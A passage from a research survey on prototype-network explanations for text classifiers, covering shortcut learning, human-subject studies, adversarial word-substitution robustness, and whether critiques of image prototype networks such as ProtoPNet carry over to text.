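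Using a classifier trained on unbiased reviews, they also measured how far training had shifted each word's neighbours between positive and negative. The average change was 67.4 percentage points for "movie" and 0.03 for "film", which they had not tied to a label. The two words mean nearly the same thing but now had very different embeddings, so replacing one with the other could change a review's label or its closest prototypes.

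Limiting how far training could move the embeddings reduced the change for "movie" to between 2 and 5 points. A frozen encoder, like the one Fanconi and colleagues used, prevents this movement, but the layers after the encoder can still learn to rely on a name.

A correlation in the training data doesn't prove that the classifier uses it. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, separates the features that correlate with a label from the smaller set that the trained model uses. If "Spielberg" appears in many displayed sentences, the classifier may be using the name as a shortcut. Changing the name in new reviews would test this.

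### Finding shortcuts with other kinds of examples

The closest evidence comes from explanations that show training examples without using prototypes. Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, studied a BERT classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They retrieved the training examples nearest to an input in the classifier's embedding space.

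In one case, the first sentence described a man in white and orange shirts jumping into the air, and the second said his feet were not touching the ground. BERT wrongly called this a contradiction. The four nearest training examples were all contradictions that mentioned colours. Rajani and colleagues suspected that BERT had linked colour words with contradiction. LIME also ranked the colour words highly.

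Example-based explanation succeeded here, but a single sentence would not have been enough. The researchers noticed the pattern because four examples about different people shared an irrelevant feature, and they still needed another method to support their suspicion. They also chose the examples for this particular input, which a prototype network can't do.

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, chose examples differently, using influence functions, which estimate how much a prediction would change if a particular example had counted for more or less in training. They studied a known shortcut in the same kind of task, which is to assume that one sentence follows from another if the two share most of their words.

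In one test item, the task was to decide whether "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from a passive version of the same sentence. The most influential training examples were about unrelated topics, such as having fun and price caps, but their paired sentences also shared many words. These examples would have baffled a reader who compared topics, although a reader who already suspected the classifier of relying on shared words could have recognised that shortcut.

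Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov warn that finding a shortcut in the most influential examples is a "*necessary* but not *sufficient*" condition for concluding that the model used it. For prototypes, this condition isn't necessary, because the displayed sentence may lack the feature that brought the input close to the prototype vector.

### Nine people and a planted shortcut

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, tested whether people could find planted shortcuts. They altered IMDB film reviews in three ways. In one version, they inserted one of six neutral adjectives into positive reviews. In another, they replaced the names in positive reviews with one of six common first names. In the third, positive reviews had male pronouns and negative reviews had female ones. In the test reviews, these words did not predict the label.

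Nine graduate students with experience of similar models each completed three tasks, with a different shortcut and kind of explanation in each. They saw ten reviews that the classifier had misclassified, tried to name the planted words, and could enter their own texts to see how the classifier responded.

| Explanation | Planted words identified (%) | Texts tried | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
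| Influential training reviews | 3.7 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted words in the input | 31.6 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training reviews with highlighted words | 47.0 | 28.6 | 10.1 |

With training reviews alone, students found almost nothing and mostly gave up early. Highlighting words in the reviews made them by far the most useful explanation. This suggests that examples can contain the necessary information but people need help finding it.

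Nine people is a very small sample, and the random pairing of shortcuts with explanations may have given one method easier shortcuts than another. The reviews were also long, and a planted adjective would be easier to notice in a displayed sentence of fifteen words than in a review of several hundred. The study didn't involve prototypes, and no study seems to have asked people to find a shortcut using a text prototype network.

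When the researchers examined a classifier that labels tweets as hateful, offensive or neither, even they saw no obvious pattern in the influential training tweets without highlighting. The highlighting pointed to exclamation marks, among other things. When they hid exclamation marks from the classifier, 7.6 per cent of its labels changed, compared with 1.8 per cent when they hid a random word or symbol. This real classifier therefore relied on exclamation marks, as the invented network in the first section does.

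One method that Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried would suit prototype networks well. Some IMDB reviews contain a numerical rating, such as "8/10", which gives away the label. For each of 100 such reviews, they compared the training reviews whose embeddings were most similar to it with those whose embeddings were least similar, and listed the words that best distinguished the two groups. A number from 1 to 10 was among the top five words in 99 cases. Researchers could do the same with the training texts nearest to and farthest from a prototype, then show the distinguishing words beside the prototype's displayed sentence.

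### Surface features in prototype networks

Some text prototype networks seem to pick up surface features. For example, Proto-Trex's attention layer favors punctuation and common words. This could be a shortcut, but the vectors of punctuation marks also reflect the surrounding words, so the network may have used them to detect praise in a review. Deleting the punctuation while keeping the praise would show whether the network relies on the punctuation itself or on the praise.

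Friedrich and colleagues hope that people who inspect and correct prototypes can catch "Clever-Hans moments" early. The phrase refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. However, none of the paper's three experimental questions is about shortcuts. Deleting a prototype that mentions Spielberg might not remove a shortcut based on his name, because the encoder would still place reviews containing the name near the remaining positive prototypes.

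Han and colleagues built a detector of machine-written text. They assigned each test text to its closest prototype of the correct class and described the resulting groups with 21 measurements of writing style, such as sentence length, quotation marks and first-person words. In one group of machine-written texts, 77.6 per cent contained quotations, while 98.6 per cent of the texts in one human-written group used the first person.

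These descriptions can mislead because topic and style are correlated. For example, 83.7 per cent of the texts in another human group used the first person, but a similar share of other human texts from the same sources did too, so first-person words don't distinguish that prototype. The difference in quotations remained in this comparison, at about 45 percentage points.

A different sample of texts would give much the same description of each prototype. Han and colleagues repeatedly split the test texts into halves, described every prototype separately from each half, and compared the two descriptions using cosine similarity, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The average was 0.837 for machine prototypes and 0.908 for human ones. They didn't edit any texts in this test, so it doesn't show whether a small change of wording would move a text to another prototype.

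Style is a legitimate clue to whether a machine wrote a text, so a prototype's surface features aren't necessarily shortcuts. Relying on features of particular sources would be a problem, though. When Han and colleagues left one source of short stories out of training, the detector recognised only 13.92 per cent of the human-written stories from that source, compared with 95.81 per cent of human texts in the test with familiar sources. Unfamiliar texts are harder in many ways, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the detector used a shortcut. But descriptions of the prototypes on familiar texts would not have predicted it.

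### Attacks on text prototype networks

Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, tested whether prototype networks still assign the same label when an attacker edits the text. They built networks on BERT, BART and Electra encoders and compared them with classifiers that used the same encoders without prototypes. In both, they trained only the encoder's last layer. The two were about equally accurate on unedited texts from the three main datasets.

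They used five automatic attacks. TextFooler and PWWS replace influential words with synonyms. BAE uses BERT to suggest words that fit the context. DeepWordBug makes small spelling changes, and TextBugger changes either characters or words. In one example, digits and spaces replace some of the letters in "embarrassingly foolish".

In the targeted setting, the attack tries edits on the classifier under test until a correct label becomes wrong. The success rate is the percentage of attacks that achieve this, so lower is better. These figures average the published results over the five attacks and three encoders:

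| Dataset | Plain classifier | Prototypes, best settings | Prototypes, average over settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (four news topics) | 59.2 | 38.8 | 49.1 |
| DBPedia (nine kinds of encyclopedia entry) | 37.2 | 20.7 | 26.0 |
| IMDB (positive and negative film reviews) | 82.4 | 53.7 | 67.6 |

The prototype networks with the best settings did better against every attack, on every dataset and with every encoder. But Sourati and colleagues chose those settings because they gave the most robust results. The options they list for the number of prototypes, the distance measure and the training penalties allow 270 combinations, and the best of many networks will look better than a typical one partly by luck. The averages in the last column don't have this problem, and the prototype networks still do better on them.

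The evidence is weaker in the static setting, where Sourati and colleagues kept only edits from attacks that had fooled other models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT classifiers). This table shows accuracy on the edited texts. The last column is for plain classifiers also trained on edited texts, a defence called adversarial training.

| Dataset | Plain | Prototypes, best settings | Prototypes, average over settings | Plain with adversarial training |
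|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 69.7 | 76.1 | 68.4 | 73.0 |
| DBPedia | 71.9 | 75.5 | 69.6 | 84.9 |
| IMDB | 85.5 | 87.2 | 78.7 | 90.2 |
| Adversarial GLUE | 38.7 | 55.7 | 47.0 | Not tested |

The 148 edited film-review sentences come from Adversarial GLUE, a separate benchmark. Across all four datasets, prototypes with the best settings beat the plain classifier in 45 of 48 comparisons, but prototypes averaged over settings beat it in only 15. The average is somewhat unfair to prototypes because it includes settings nobody would choose, such as two prototypes for nine classes. It would be fairer to choose the settings on one set of attacked texts and test them on another.

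Adversarial training beat the best prototype networks in 32 of 45 comparisons, but it needs extra data, and training on known attacks may help less against new ones. Sourati and colleagues argue for prototypes when such data is unavailable, because the design adds robustness without it. The two methods could also be combined, but the researchers didn't test this.

They also report that in every static comparison, at least one prototype network beat GPT-4o and Llama 3. This is weak evidence about robustness. On AG News, the edits hardly affected GPT-4o, which averaged 72.0 per cent on the edited texts and 71.4 per cent on the originals. It scored lower than the trained classifiers because it was worse at assigning that dataset's categories, even on the original texts.

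The prototype networks were easier to attack when they had only two prototypes, while the results for 4, 8, 16 and 64 prototypes were similar. Sourati and colleagues suggest that two prototypes can't capture enough patterns to separate the classes.

The other harmful setting was a very strong clustering penalty, which pulls training texts towards their nearest prototype. The paper suggests that the strong penalty makes the embeddings less varied, but its figures are hard to interpret, because the spread of distances is about nine times larger with the strong penalty than with the moderate one. Tight clusters may help the displayed sentences represent nearby texts, but if the effect is real, they also make the labels easier to change.

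### Were the edits harmless?

Sourati and colleagues checked whether the edits preserved meaning by comparing the original and edited texts with an OpenAI embedding model, and found an average similarity of 0.97. But similarity can be high even when an important word has changed. In one of their examples, an attack changed a text about a sixth-century Welsh saint so that it described a "street of North Wales", and the network changed its label from "Agent", the category that includes people, to "Place". They count this as an error, although "Place" is a reasonable label for a street.

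Paraphrases are a better test of harmless rewording, because they aren't chosen to cause mistakes. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased the texts, accuracy barely changed for either kind of classifier. On IMDB reviews, the plain BERT classifier fell from 95.5 to 94.2 per cent and the prototype version from 95.2 to 95.0. Ordinary rewording therefore seems to have little effect on the label, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the explanation changes.

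### The same label with different prototypes

A network can give the same label for different reasons before and after an edit. Sourati and colleagues provide three examples from DBPedia, with the two prototypes that the final layer used most:

| Subject and edit | Top two prototypes before | Top two prototypes after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diocese of Barra, "diocese" becomes "bishop" | Two for places | The same two | Place, unchanged |
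| Inta Ezergailis, "professor emerita" becomes "poet and scholar" | Two for agents | One of the same, and one for works | Agent, unchanged |
| Saint Eigrad, "saint" becomes "street" | Two for agents | Two for places | Agent becomes Place |

They write that the network classified the first two correctly because its prototypes were unchanged. For Ezergailis, however, the label stayed the same but one of the two prototypes in the explanation changed. The new prototype may even be appropriate, since poets write works and the edit changed what the text says about her.

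Unchanged prototypes also probably do not explain an unchanged label, since both stay the same because the edit did not move the embedding very far. Explaining the robustness would require knowing why the encoder gave the two versions similar embeddings.

The prototypes in this network are also quite general. Sourati and colleagues observe that the training texts near each prototype mostly share a class label. For example, one prototype for places lies near descriptions of a military base in Okinawa and a Turkish seaside resort. If a prototype represents little more than its class, the top prototypes will stay the same whenever the label does, but the explanation will add little to the label.

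### Measuring the overlap

A simple measure of stability is the share of the top five prototypes that stay in the top five after an edit:

overlap = (number of prototypes in both top fives) / 5

In this invented example, someone changes the soup review to "The soup was wonderful and the server was kind". The network has seven positive prototypes, and the table shows how much each contributes to "positive":

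| Displayed sentence | Contribution with "waiter" | Contribution with "server" |
|---|---|---|
| "Delicious food and such friendly staff." | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| "Our waiter could not have been nicer." | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| "Loved the dinner, loved the service." | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "The waiter recommended a lovely wine." | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| "Best soup in town." | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "Our server was a delight." | 0.5 | 1.4 |
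| "Cheerful servers, quick kitchen." | 0.4 | 1.3 |

"Positive" scores 6.9 both times. If "negative" scores 1.0 both times, the probability of "positive" stays at 0.997. But two sentences about servers replace the two about waiters in the top five, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. A test that recorded only the label or the probability would miss this change.

Researchers need to compare the overlap between the top five prototypes before and after an edit with the overlap expected by chance. In a network with five prototypes per class, like Proto-Trex, the top five for a positive review will usually be the five positive prototypes, so the overlap will be close to 1 whatever the edit. It would be better to compare only the top one or two in such a network. With 700 prototypes per class, as in some versions of proto-lm, two random sets of five from the same class would share almost nothing, so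 even a modest overlap would suggest that the explanation is stable. Where several prototypes display the same sentence, researchers should count sentences instead of prototypes.

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov used a similar measure for influence functions. They deleted one word from a text and checked how many of the ten most influential training examples, out of 10,000, remained in the top ten. For sentiment, the overlap was 84.2 per cent when they deleted a word of medium importance and 65.2 per cent when they deleted the word that most supported the prediction. For the sentence-pair task, the figures were 79.3 and 46.0 per cent. These results show that a one-word edit can noticeably change the list of examples, although deleting a word is a cruder change than replacing it with a synonym.

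The overlap should stay high after harmless edits and fall when the meaning changes, for example when "kind" becomes "rude". The second test is needed because a network that displayed the same five sentences for every review would score 1 on the first. If the overlap averaged 0.9 for synonyms and 0.88 for reversals of meaning, the explanation would be stable only because it hardly responds to the text.

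A low overlap doesn't show that the explanation is unfaithful, because the fault may lie with the classifier. If the classifier has learned to treat "movie" as a complaint and "film" as neutral, replacing one with the other changes how it processes the review, and a faithful explanation should change too. An auditor could look for such shortcuts by replacing "Spielberg" with the names of other directors in many reviews and recording which prototypes gain or lose the most. This would work even if none of the displayed sentences contained the name, so that reading them couldn't reveal the shortcut.

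## Do the critiques of image prototype networks apply to text?

Most published criticism of prototype explanations concerns image classifiers. Text prototype networks borrow much of their design from image prototype networks, so they may share their faults. But some critiques depend on features of images that text lacks. For example, one can alter a photograph without anyone noticing, which is rarely possible with a sentence.

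### How ProtoPNet recognises a bird

The critiques mostly concern ProtoPNet, a part-prototype network that classifies images by comparing patches of them with learned prototypical patches, such as a woodpecker's head. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained it to recognise 200 species of bird. Ming and Qu drew on an early version of ProtoPNet for ProSeNet, and proto-lm starts training with the same weights.

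ProtoPNet's encoder turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 7 × 7 vectors, one for each region. Each of the 2,000 prototypes, ten per species, is a single vector. The network measures the distance d between a prototype and each of the 49 vectors in the grid, then converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when d is 0. For each prototype, only the highest of the 49 similarities counts, and each species' score is a weighted sum of these highest similarities. In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker has a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of the species' head and 4.392 to a prototype of its wing.

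Projection replaces each prototype vector with the vector of the nearest region in a training photograph of the same species. To display this region, ProtoPNet enlarges the grid of 49 similarities to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle around the 5 per cent of pixels with the highest similarity. Users see a rectangle in the new photograph beside a rectangle in the training photograph.

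### Matches that people can't see

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that a pair of image patches explains a prediction only if people and the network agree on what looks similar. They ran two experiments in which people and ProtoPNet disagreed.

In the first, they took a correctly classified photograph in which a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's head. They searched for pixel changes that would move the match elsewhere, limiting each change to 8 of 255 brightness levels, which is too small for people to see. ProtoPNet still classified the species correctly, but it matched the head prototype with the bird's stomach, and more strongly than it had matched the head before.

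They repeated the attack on 200 photographs and counted a success if they could move the match for at least one of the five most similar prototypes. They succeeded with 99.5 per cent of photographs for one encoder and 93.0 per cent for another. This count is generous because the other four matches may not have moved.

In the second experiment, they used JPEG compression, which leaves faint artefacts in a photograph. They compressed all the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 unchanged, as might happen if the photographs came from two sources. Networks trained on this collection labelled 80 to 82 per cent of test photographs correctly when those of the same 100 species were compressed, but only 45 to 50 per cent when none were. In the published examples, the similarity to the top prototype fell sharply without compression, although the compressed and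 uncompressed photographs look nearly identical to the human eye.

These experiments reveal different faults. In the first, ProtoPNet did compute a high similarity between the head prototype and the stomach, so the explanation is accurate, though the match is baffling. In the second, the artefacts are a shortcut that the explanation does not show, so a user would think that the shape or colour of the head had produced the match.

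Training can reduce both problems. When Hoffmann and colleagues included attacked photographs in training, the success rate of the first attack fell to 34.0 and 27.0 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell, from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent for one encoder and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent for the other. The remedy for compression reduced accuracy much less. When they compressed a random half of the training photographs, whatever the species, accuracy on uncompressed photographs was 76 to 78 per cent, compared with 76 to 80 per cent for networks trained without compression. The similarities became much more stable, though the problem did not disappear.

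The first experiment is hard to repeat with text because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, although invisible or look-alike characters are almost as hard to notice. An attacker can instead use synonyms that readers would consider harmless. As the previous section described, such edits can change the label that a text prototype network gives. The equivalent of the stomach example, however, would keep the label and change only the explanation. One could search for synonyms that leave the soup review "positive" but make "Lovely view from the terrace" its top prototype. No one seems to have tried this. A short review allows far fewer edits than a photograph with 50,176 pixels, so the attack would probably succeed less often.

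The problem shown by the compression experiment can also arise in text. It requires only that some trace of a text's source correlates with its label and that the encoder picks it up. Suppose all the positive reviews in a training set came from a website that uses curly quotation marks, and all the negative ones from a website that uses straight ones. The network could match reviews by their quotation marks, even though the displayed sentences contained praise or complaints. The same simple remedy should work for text, since one could randomise the quotation marks during training.

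Fanconi and colleagues accept the critique for their own text network. In their limitations section, they write that the network still relies on a "black box encoder" and that manipulated inputs can lead to interpretations that people wouldn't share. Claudio Fanconi also worked on the paper that made the critique. The team cites the image experiments but did not repeat them with text, so their acceptance is not new evidence.

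### What lies outside the rectangle

ProtoPNet's rectangles may also mislead people about which part of a photograph mattered. Each vector in the grid depends on much more than its own region, because the encoder repeatedly combines neighbouring regions, and enlarging a grid of 49 values to the size of the photograph is imprecise. The rectangle can therefore leave out pixels that affected the match and include others that did not, as Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) describe in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*.

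Other researchers developed Prototypical Relevance Propagation, which traces a similarity back through the encoder's layers to individual pixels. The pixels it highlights can differ from the region in ProtoPNet's rectangle. For a prototype of the red-breasted merganser, a kind of duck, the rectangle shows the back of the head, but the tracing method highlights the beak. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that the tracing method often picked out nearby edges and did not always make the prototype easier to understand.

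Adding random noise everywhere else in the photograph tests whether such highlighting is complete. If it is, the similarity and location of the match should barely change. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, ran this test with the tracing method on ProtoPNet and two later networks, ProtoPool and PIPNet. ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes, while PIPNet has no separate prototype vectors and treats each dimension of the encoder's output as a prototype. The highlighting was most complete for PIPNet, while ProtoPNet's matches depended on wider areas than the method showed. A better highlighting method therefore isn't enough if the encoder mixes information from the whole picture.

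Word-level Proto-Trex has this problem too, since the vectors of its highlighted words also reflect the rest of the text. The mixing may be greater than in images, because every word in BERT can influence the vector of every other word from the first layer, whereas ProtoPNet's encoder needs several layers to combine distant regions.

Sentence-level prototypes avoid the problem in this form, because the user sees the whole text that the encoder read. However, the user can't see which words produced the match. Fanconi and colleagues try to solve this by highlighting words, and their test is in one respect better than the evidence for images, since keeping only the highlighted words barely lowered the network's confidence. But they measured the prediction, not the similarity to a particular prototype. To copy the noise test, one could keep the highlighted words, replace the others with words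 from unrelated reviews, and measure that similarity again.

### Unconvincing matches and trusted mistakes

HIVE is a set of tests for whether explanations help people judge an image classifier. In the supplement to *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) describe two tasks, each with 50 Mechanical Turk workers per type of explanation. In the agreement task, participants saw ten photographs, each with one prediction and its explanation, and rated from 1 to 4 how confident they were that the prediction was correct. Half of the predictions were wrong.

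In the distinction task, participants saw explanations for four possible predictions and had to choose the correct prediction. For ProtoPNet, the researchers used only four photographs because the explanations were complex. The ProtoPNet studies still took 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as studies of simpler explanations that highlighted parts of the photograph.

The results for two of these simpler methods, GradCAM and BagNet, show how readily people accept mistakes. They also show what happens when people see training examples. In some versions of the agreement task, participants also saw three photographs of the predicted species:

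| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted (%) | Wrong predictions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| GradCAM with three photographs | 83.2 | 63.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 |
| BagNet with three photographs | 83.6 | 55.6 |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions in every version. But ordinary photographs of the species helped them accept more correct predictions without accepting more wrong ones, even though the network had not matched any part of these photographs with the new photograph. A prototype explanation would have to help participants more than these photographs did to show that its matches are useful.

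Participants also rated, from 1 to 4, how similar each ProtoPNet prototype was to its matched region. To avoid influencing them, Kim, Meister and colleagues removed ProtoPNet's similarity scores and shuffled the prototypes. Participants' ratings did not correlate significantly with ProtoPNet's. The rank correlation was −0.52 (p = 0.12) in the agreement task and −0.25 (p = 0.49) in the distinction task. They treat negative values as agreement, presumably because they ranked the closest prototype as 1.

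The conclusion that people and ProtoPNet judge similarity differently is based on weak evidence. The p-values imply that each correlation was calculated from only about ten data points. With so few, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.63 to be significant, so −0.52 is compatible with considerable agreement between people and the network.

The ratings did predict people's decisions. In the agreement task, participants rated the prototypes 2.9 on average when they accepted the prediction and 2.0 when they rejected it. Kim, Meister and colleagues take this as a sign that participants understood how ProtoPNet reasons. It also means that people will probably accept a wrong prediction if its prototypes are convincing.

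Participants were overconfident. In the distinction task, they rated their understanding of ProtoPNet at 4.1 (4 means "good") after reading an introduction and at 3.7 after learning how well they had done.

These tests suit tasks that people can't easily do themselves. Few people can tell 200 bird species apart, but nearly everyone can tell whether a restaurant review is positive, so they would notice most of a sentiment classifier's mistakes without an explanation. Propaganda is harder to recognise, and participants in Das and colleagues' study often followed ProtoTEx's wrong predictions. That result agrees with HIVE's, though it comes from only ten mislabelled sentences.

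The distinction task would also be too easy with positive and negative reviews. Propaganda techniques, such as loaded language and appeal to authority, would make it more informative. Participants would see a sentence beside the prototypes for four techniques, with the technique names hidden, and choose the set that supports the correct label.

People may still want explanations that don't help them much. On average, HIVE's participants would switch to a classifier without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. By that standard, the 2.94 points that Koulogeorge and colleagues gave up to make ProtoTEx's explanations more faithful would be an acceptable loss.

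### Prototypes that tell people little

Even an accurate match is of little use if people can't tell what the prototype represents. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues showed 15 people prototypes for ten everyday classes, such as snowmobiles. The prototypes came from ProtoPNet and from ProtoTree, a network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. In one experiment, a game of "Guess who?", people tried to name the class from its prototypes. In the other, they saw each prototype with its class and judged whether the prototype was useful and whether it was redundant.

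| Result | ProtoPNet (%) | ProtoTree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classes guessed correctly | 98 | 55 |
| Prototypes found "totally useful" | 27 | 20 |

ProtoPNet's two results are compatible, because a few good prototypes are enough to identify the class. The remaining 73 per cent of prototypes didn't get the highest grade, but they weren't necessarily useless. ProtoTree does worse at the guessing task partly because its prototypes don't belong to particular classes, and the first ones on a path through the tree may have little to do with the final label.

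The question was also about recognising the class, not understanding the network. Three of ProtoPNet's ten snowmobile prototypes show background. If the network recognises snowmobiles by the snow around them, an auditor would learn more from these background prototypes, which a person might call useless, than from a clear picture of the vehicle.

An experiment with artificial pictures supports this concern. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues created three classes, each with its own combination of three shapes, such as a cube, a sphere and a cone. They expected ProtoPNet to learn one prototype per shape. It classified the pictures accurately, but all the prototypes for one class showed only background, and some for other classes mixed parts of two shapes. Accurate classification evidently didn't require one prototype per shape.

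Text prototypes would probably get better usefulness ratings than image prototypes, because a sentence is easier to interpret than a small patch of feathers. Anyone can see that "Food was terrible" is a complaint. But the ratings would mean little for the same reason, since the user already knows from the label that the review is negative. A "Guess who?" task with only two kinds of sentiment would also be too easy.

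Redundancy clearly occurs in text, as the pruning of ProtoryNet and the shared sentences in ProtoTEx showed. Researchers could test whether people learn anything from a text prototype beyond its class by showing them its displayed sentence and two new reviews with the same sentiment, then asking which review the network places closer to the prototype. If people did no better than chance, they would be learning little more from the sentence than from the label.

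### How many prototypes settle the label?

The most precise numbers are for the critique that explanations give incomplete lists of prototypes. Soria and colleagues' method, described in an earlier section, adds the most similar prototypes to an explanation until the ones left out can't change the label. They call the result an abductive latent explanation.

Soria and colleagues (2025) applied the method to ProtoPNet on seven image datasets. On all but the simplest, handwritten digits, explanations needed more than ten prototypes on average. They conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations, which show a fixed number of top prototypes, are misleading. The averages don't prove that nearly all are. For example, correct predictions on car photographs needed 12.3 prototypes on average, but most could have needed fewer than ten if a few needed many more.

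Wrong predictions needed far more prototypes, an average of 140.6 on the same photographs. A high count could therefore serve as a warning that a prediction may be wrong, and an interface for text could show the count beside the displayed sentences.

In 2026, Soria and colleagues compared five networks on the 200 bird species. The table gives the average number of prototypes needed and the standard deviation across photographs:

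| Network | Accuracy (%) | Prototypes needed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9 | 314 | 218 |
| Gaussian version of ProtoPNet | 81.4 | 95 | 211 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5 | 67 | 44 |
| TesNet | 86.8 | 58 | 156 |
| PIPNet | 82.7 | 18 | 38 |

Prototype networks can give short explanations without losing much accuracy. PIPNet needs far fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet and is nearly as accurate. Its weights are never negative and most are zero, so few prototypes can affect any one class. TesNet, which uses cosine similarity, is more accurate than ProtoPNet and needs fewer prototypes.

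The counts are higher than the number of prototypes that matter in practice, because the simple version of the method allows combinations of similarities that no real input would produce. Suppose a text network has 500 prototypes per class, each with a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. If a review has a similarity of 0.9 to every positive prototype and 0.5 to every negative one, "positive" wins by 450 to 250. The explanation would still need all 500 positive prototypes. With fewer, the guaranteed score for "positive" would be below 450, while the hidden negative prototypes could each have a similarity of up to 0.9 and together score 450.

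The tighter limits that Soria and colleagues derive from the distances between prototypes may help more with text than with most images. A photograph in ProtoPNet usually has many vectors, while a text in ProSeNet or sentence-level Proto-Trex has only one. Two of the image sets in the 2025 study, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, also had one vector per picture. Using these distances reduced the average explanation from 41.4 prototypes to 8.7 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and from 896.6 to 323.2 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Most text prototype networks have few classes, so they are more like CIFAR-10.

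This critique's seriousness for text depends on how many prototypes the network has. Proto-Trex can display all ten of its prototypes with their contributions. In proto-lm, displaying five prototypes out of a thousand will often not be enough to determine the label. The method would need to be modified for ProtoTEx because ProtoTEx normalises its distances. Soria and colleagues leave other kinds of prototype to future work, but for a network like proto-lm the calculation would need only the prototype vectors, the similarities and the final weights.

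### Lessons from later image networks

Later image networks have reduced some of these problems. For each photograph, Schlinge and colleagues counted the prototypes whose similarity was at least a tenth of the highest. On the bird photographs, the average was 1,348 for ProtoPNet, 168 for ProtoPool and 68 for PIPNet. PIPNet's prototypes were also the most stable when the researchers changed the photographs' brightness and colours, added noise and compressed them. All three networks were less accurate than in their original papers, partly because the researchers used the same simplified set-up for each.

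PIPNet's stability probably comes from its training, which rewards the encoder for assigning two altered versions of the same patch to the same prototype. A text network could be trained the same way on paraphrases, such as the soup review with "waiter" changed to "server". The training would also have to include reversals of meaning, or the network might learn to ignore the difference between "kind" and "rude".

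However, stable prototypes can still be hard to interpret. When Schlinge and colleagues compared the highlighted areas with labelled parts of birds, they found that the prototypes of all three networks, including PIPNet, tended to match several different parts. A prototype might match a beak in one photograph and a wing in another. In text, the equivalent would be a prototype that matches complaints about price in some reviews and about noise in others. Displaying several of the prototype's nearest training sentences could reveal this.

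### Which critiques carry over

| Critique | Evidence from images | Counterpart in text | Strength of the text evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and the network see different similarities | Invisible changes moved a top match in 93.0 to 99.5% of photographs; accuracy fell from about 81 to 47% without JPEG artefacts | Synonyms that change the top prototype; formatting that goes with a label | Weak: odd matches, attacks on labels and shortcuts in other classifiers, but no attack on an explanation |
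| The display leaves out part of what the network used | Matches changed when noise was outside the highlighted area | Word vectors that depend on the whole text; sentences without highlighting | Strong for word-level prototypes, because of how the encoder works; moderate for highlighted words |
| People trust wrong predictions | People accepted 56 to 67% of wrong predictions with highlighted bird photographs | Readers who follow a wrong propaganda label | Moderate: one study with 20 sentences |
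| Many prototypes are not useful | People found 27% (ProtoPNet) and 20% (ProtoTree) totally useful | Redundant sentences, or sentences that reveal only the class | Strong for redundancy; none for usefulness |
| The top prototypes don't settle the label | Five networks needed 18 to 314 prototypes on average for birds | Five displayed sentences from a network with hundreds of prototypes | Strong in principle for large networks, but without measurements |

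Three problems with image prototype networks apply almost unchanged to text: texts can carry hidden traces of their source, word vectors contain information from beyond the highlighted words, and explanations list only a few of a network's hundreds of prototypes. All three result from how these networks compute, but only experiments can show how often they mislead people.

Two other critiques take a different form in text. An attacker who would add invisible noise to an image has to choose among synonyms instead, which leaves fewer options. Text prototypes are also readable sentences rather than unrecognisable patches, which may make a bad match harder to notice. A user can tell that something is wrong when a head prototype is matched with a stomach, but may not suspect that the network matched two fluent compliments because of their quotation marks.
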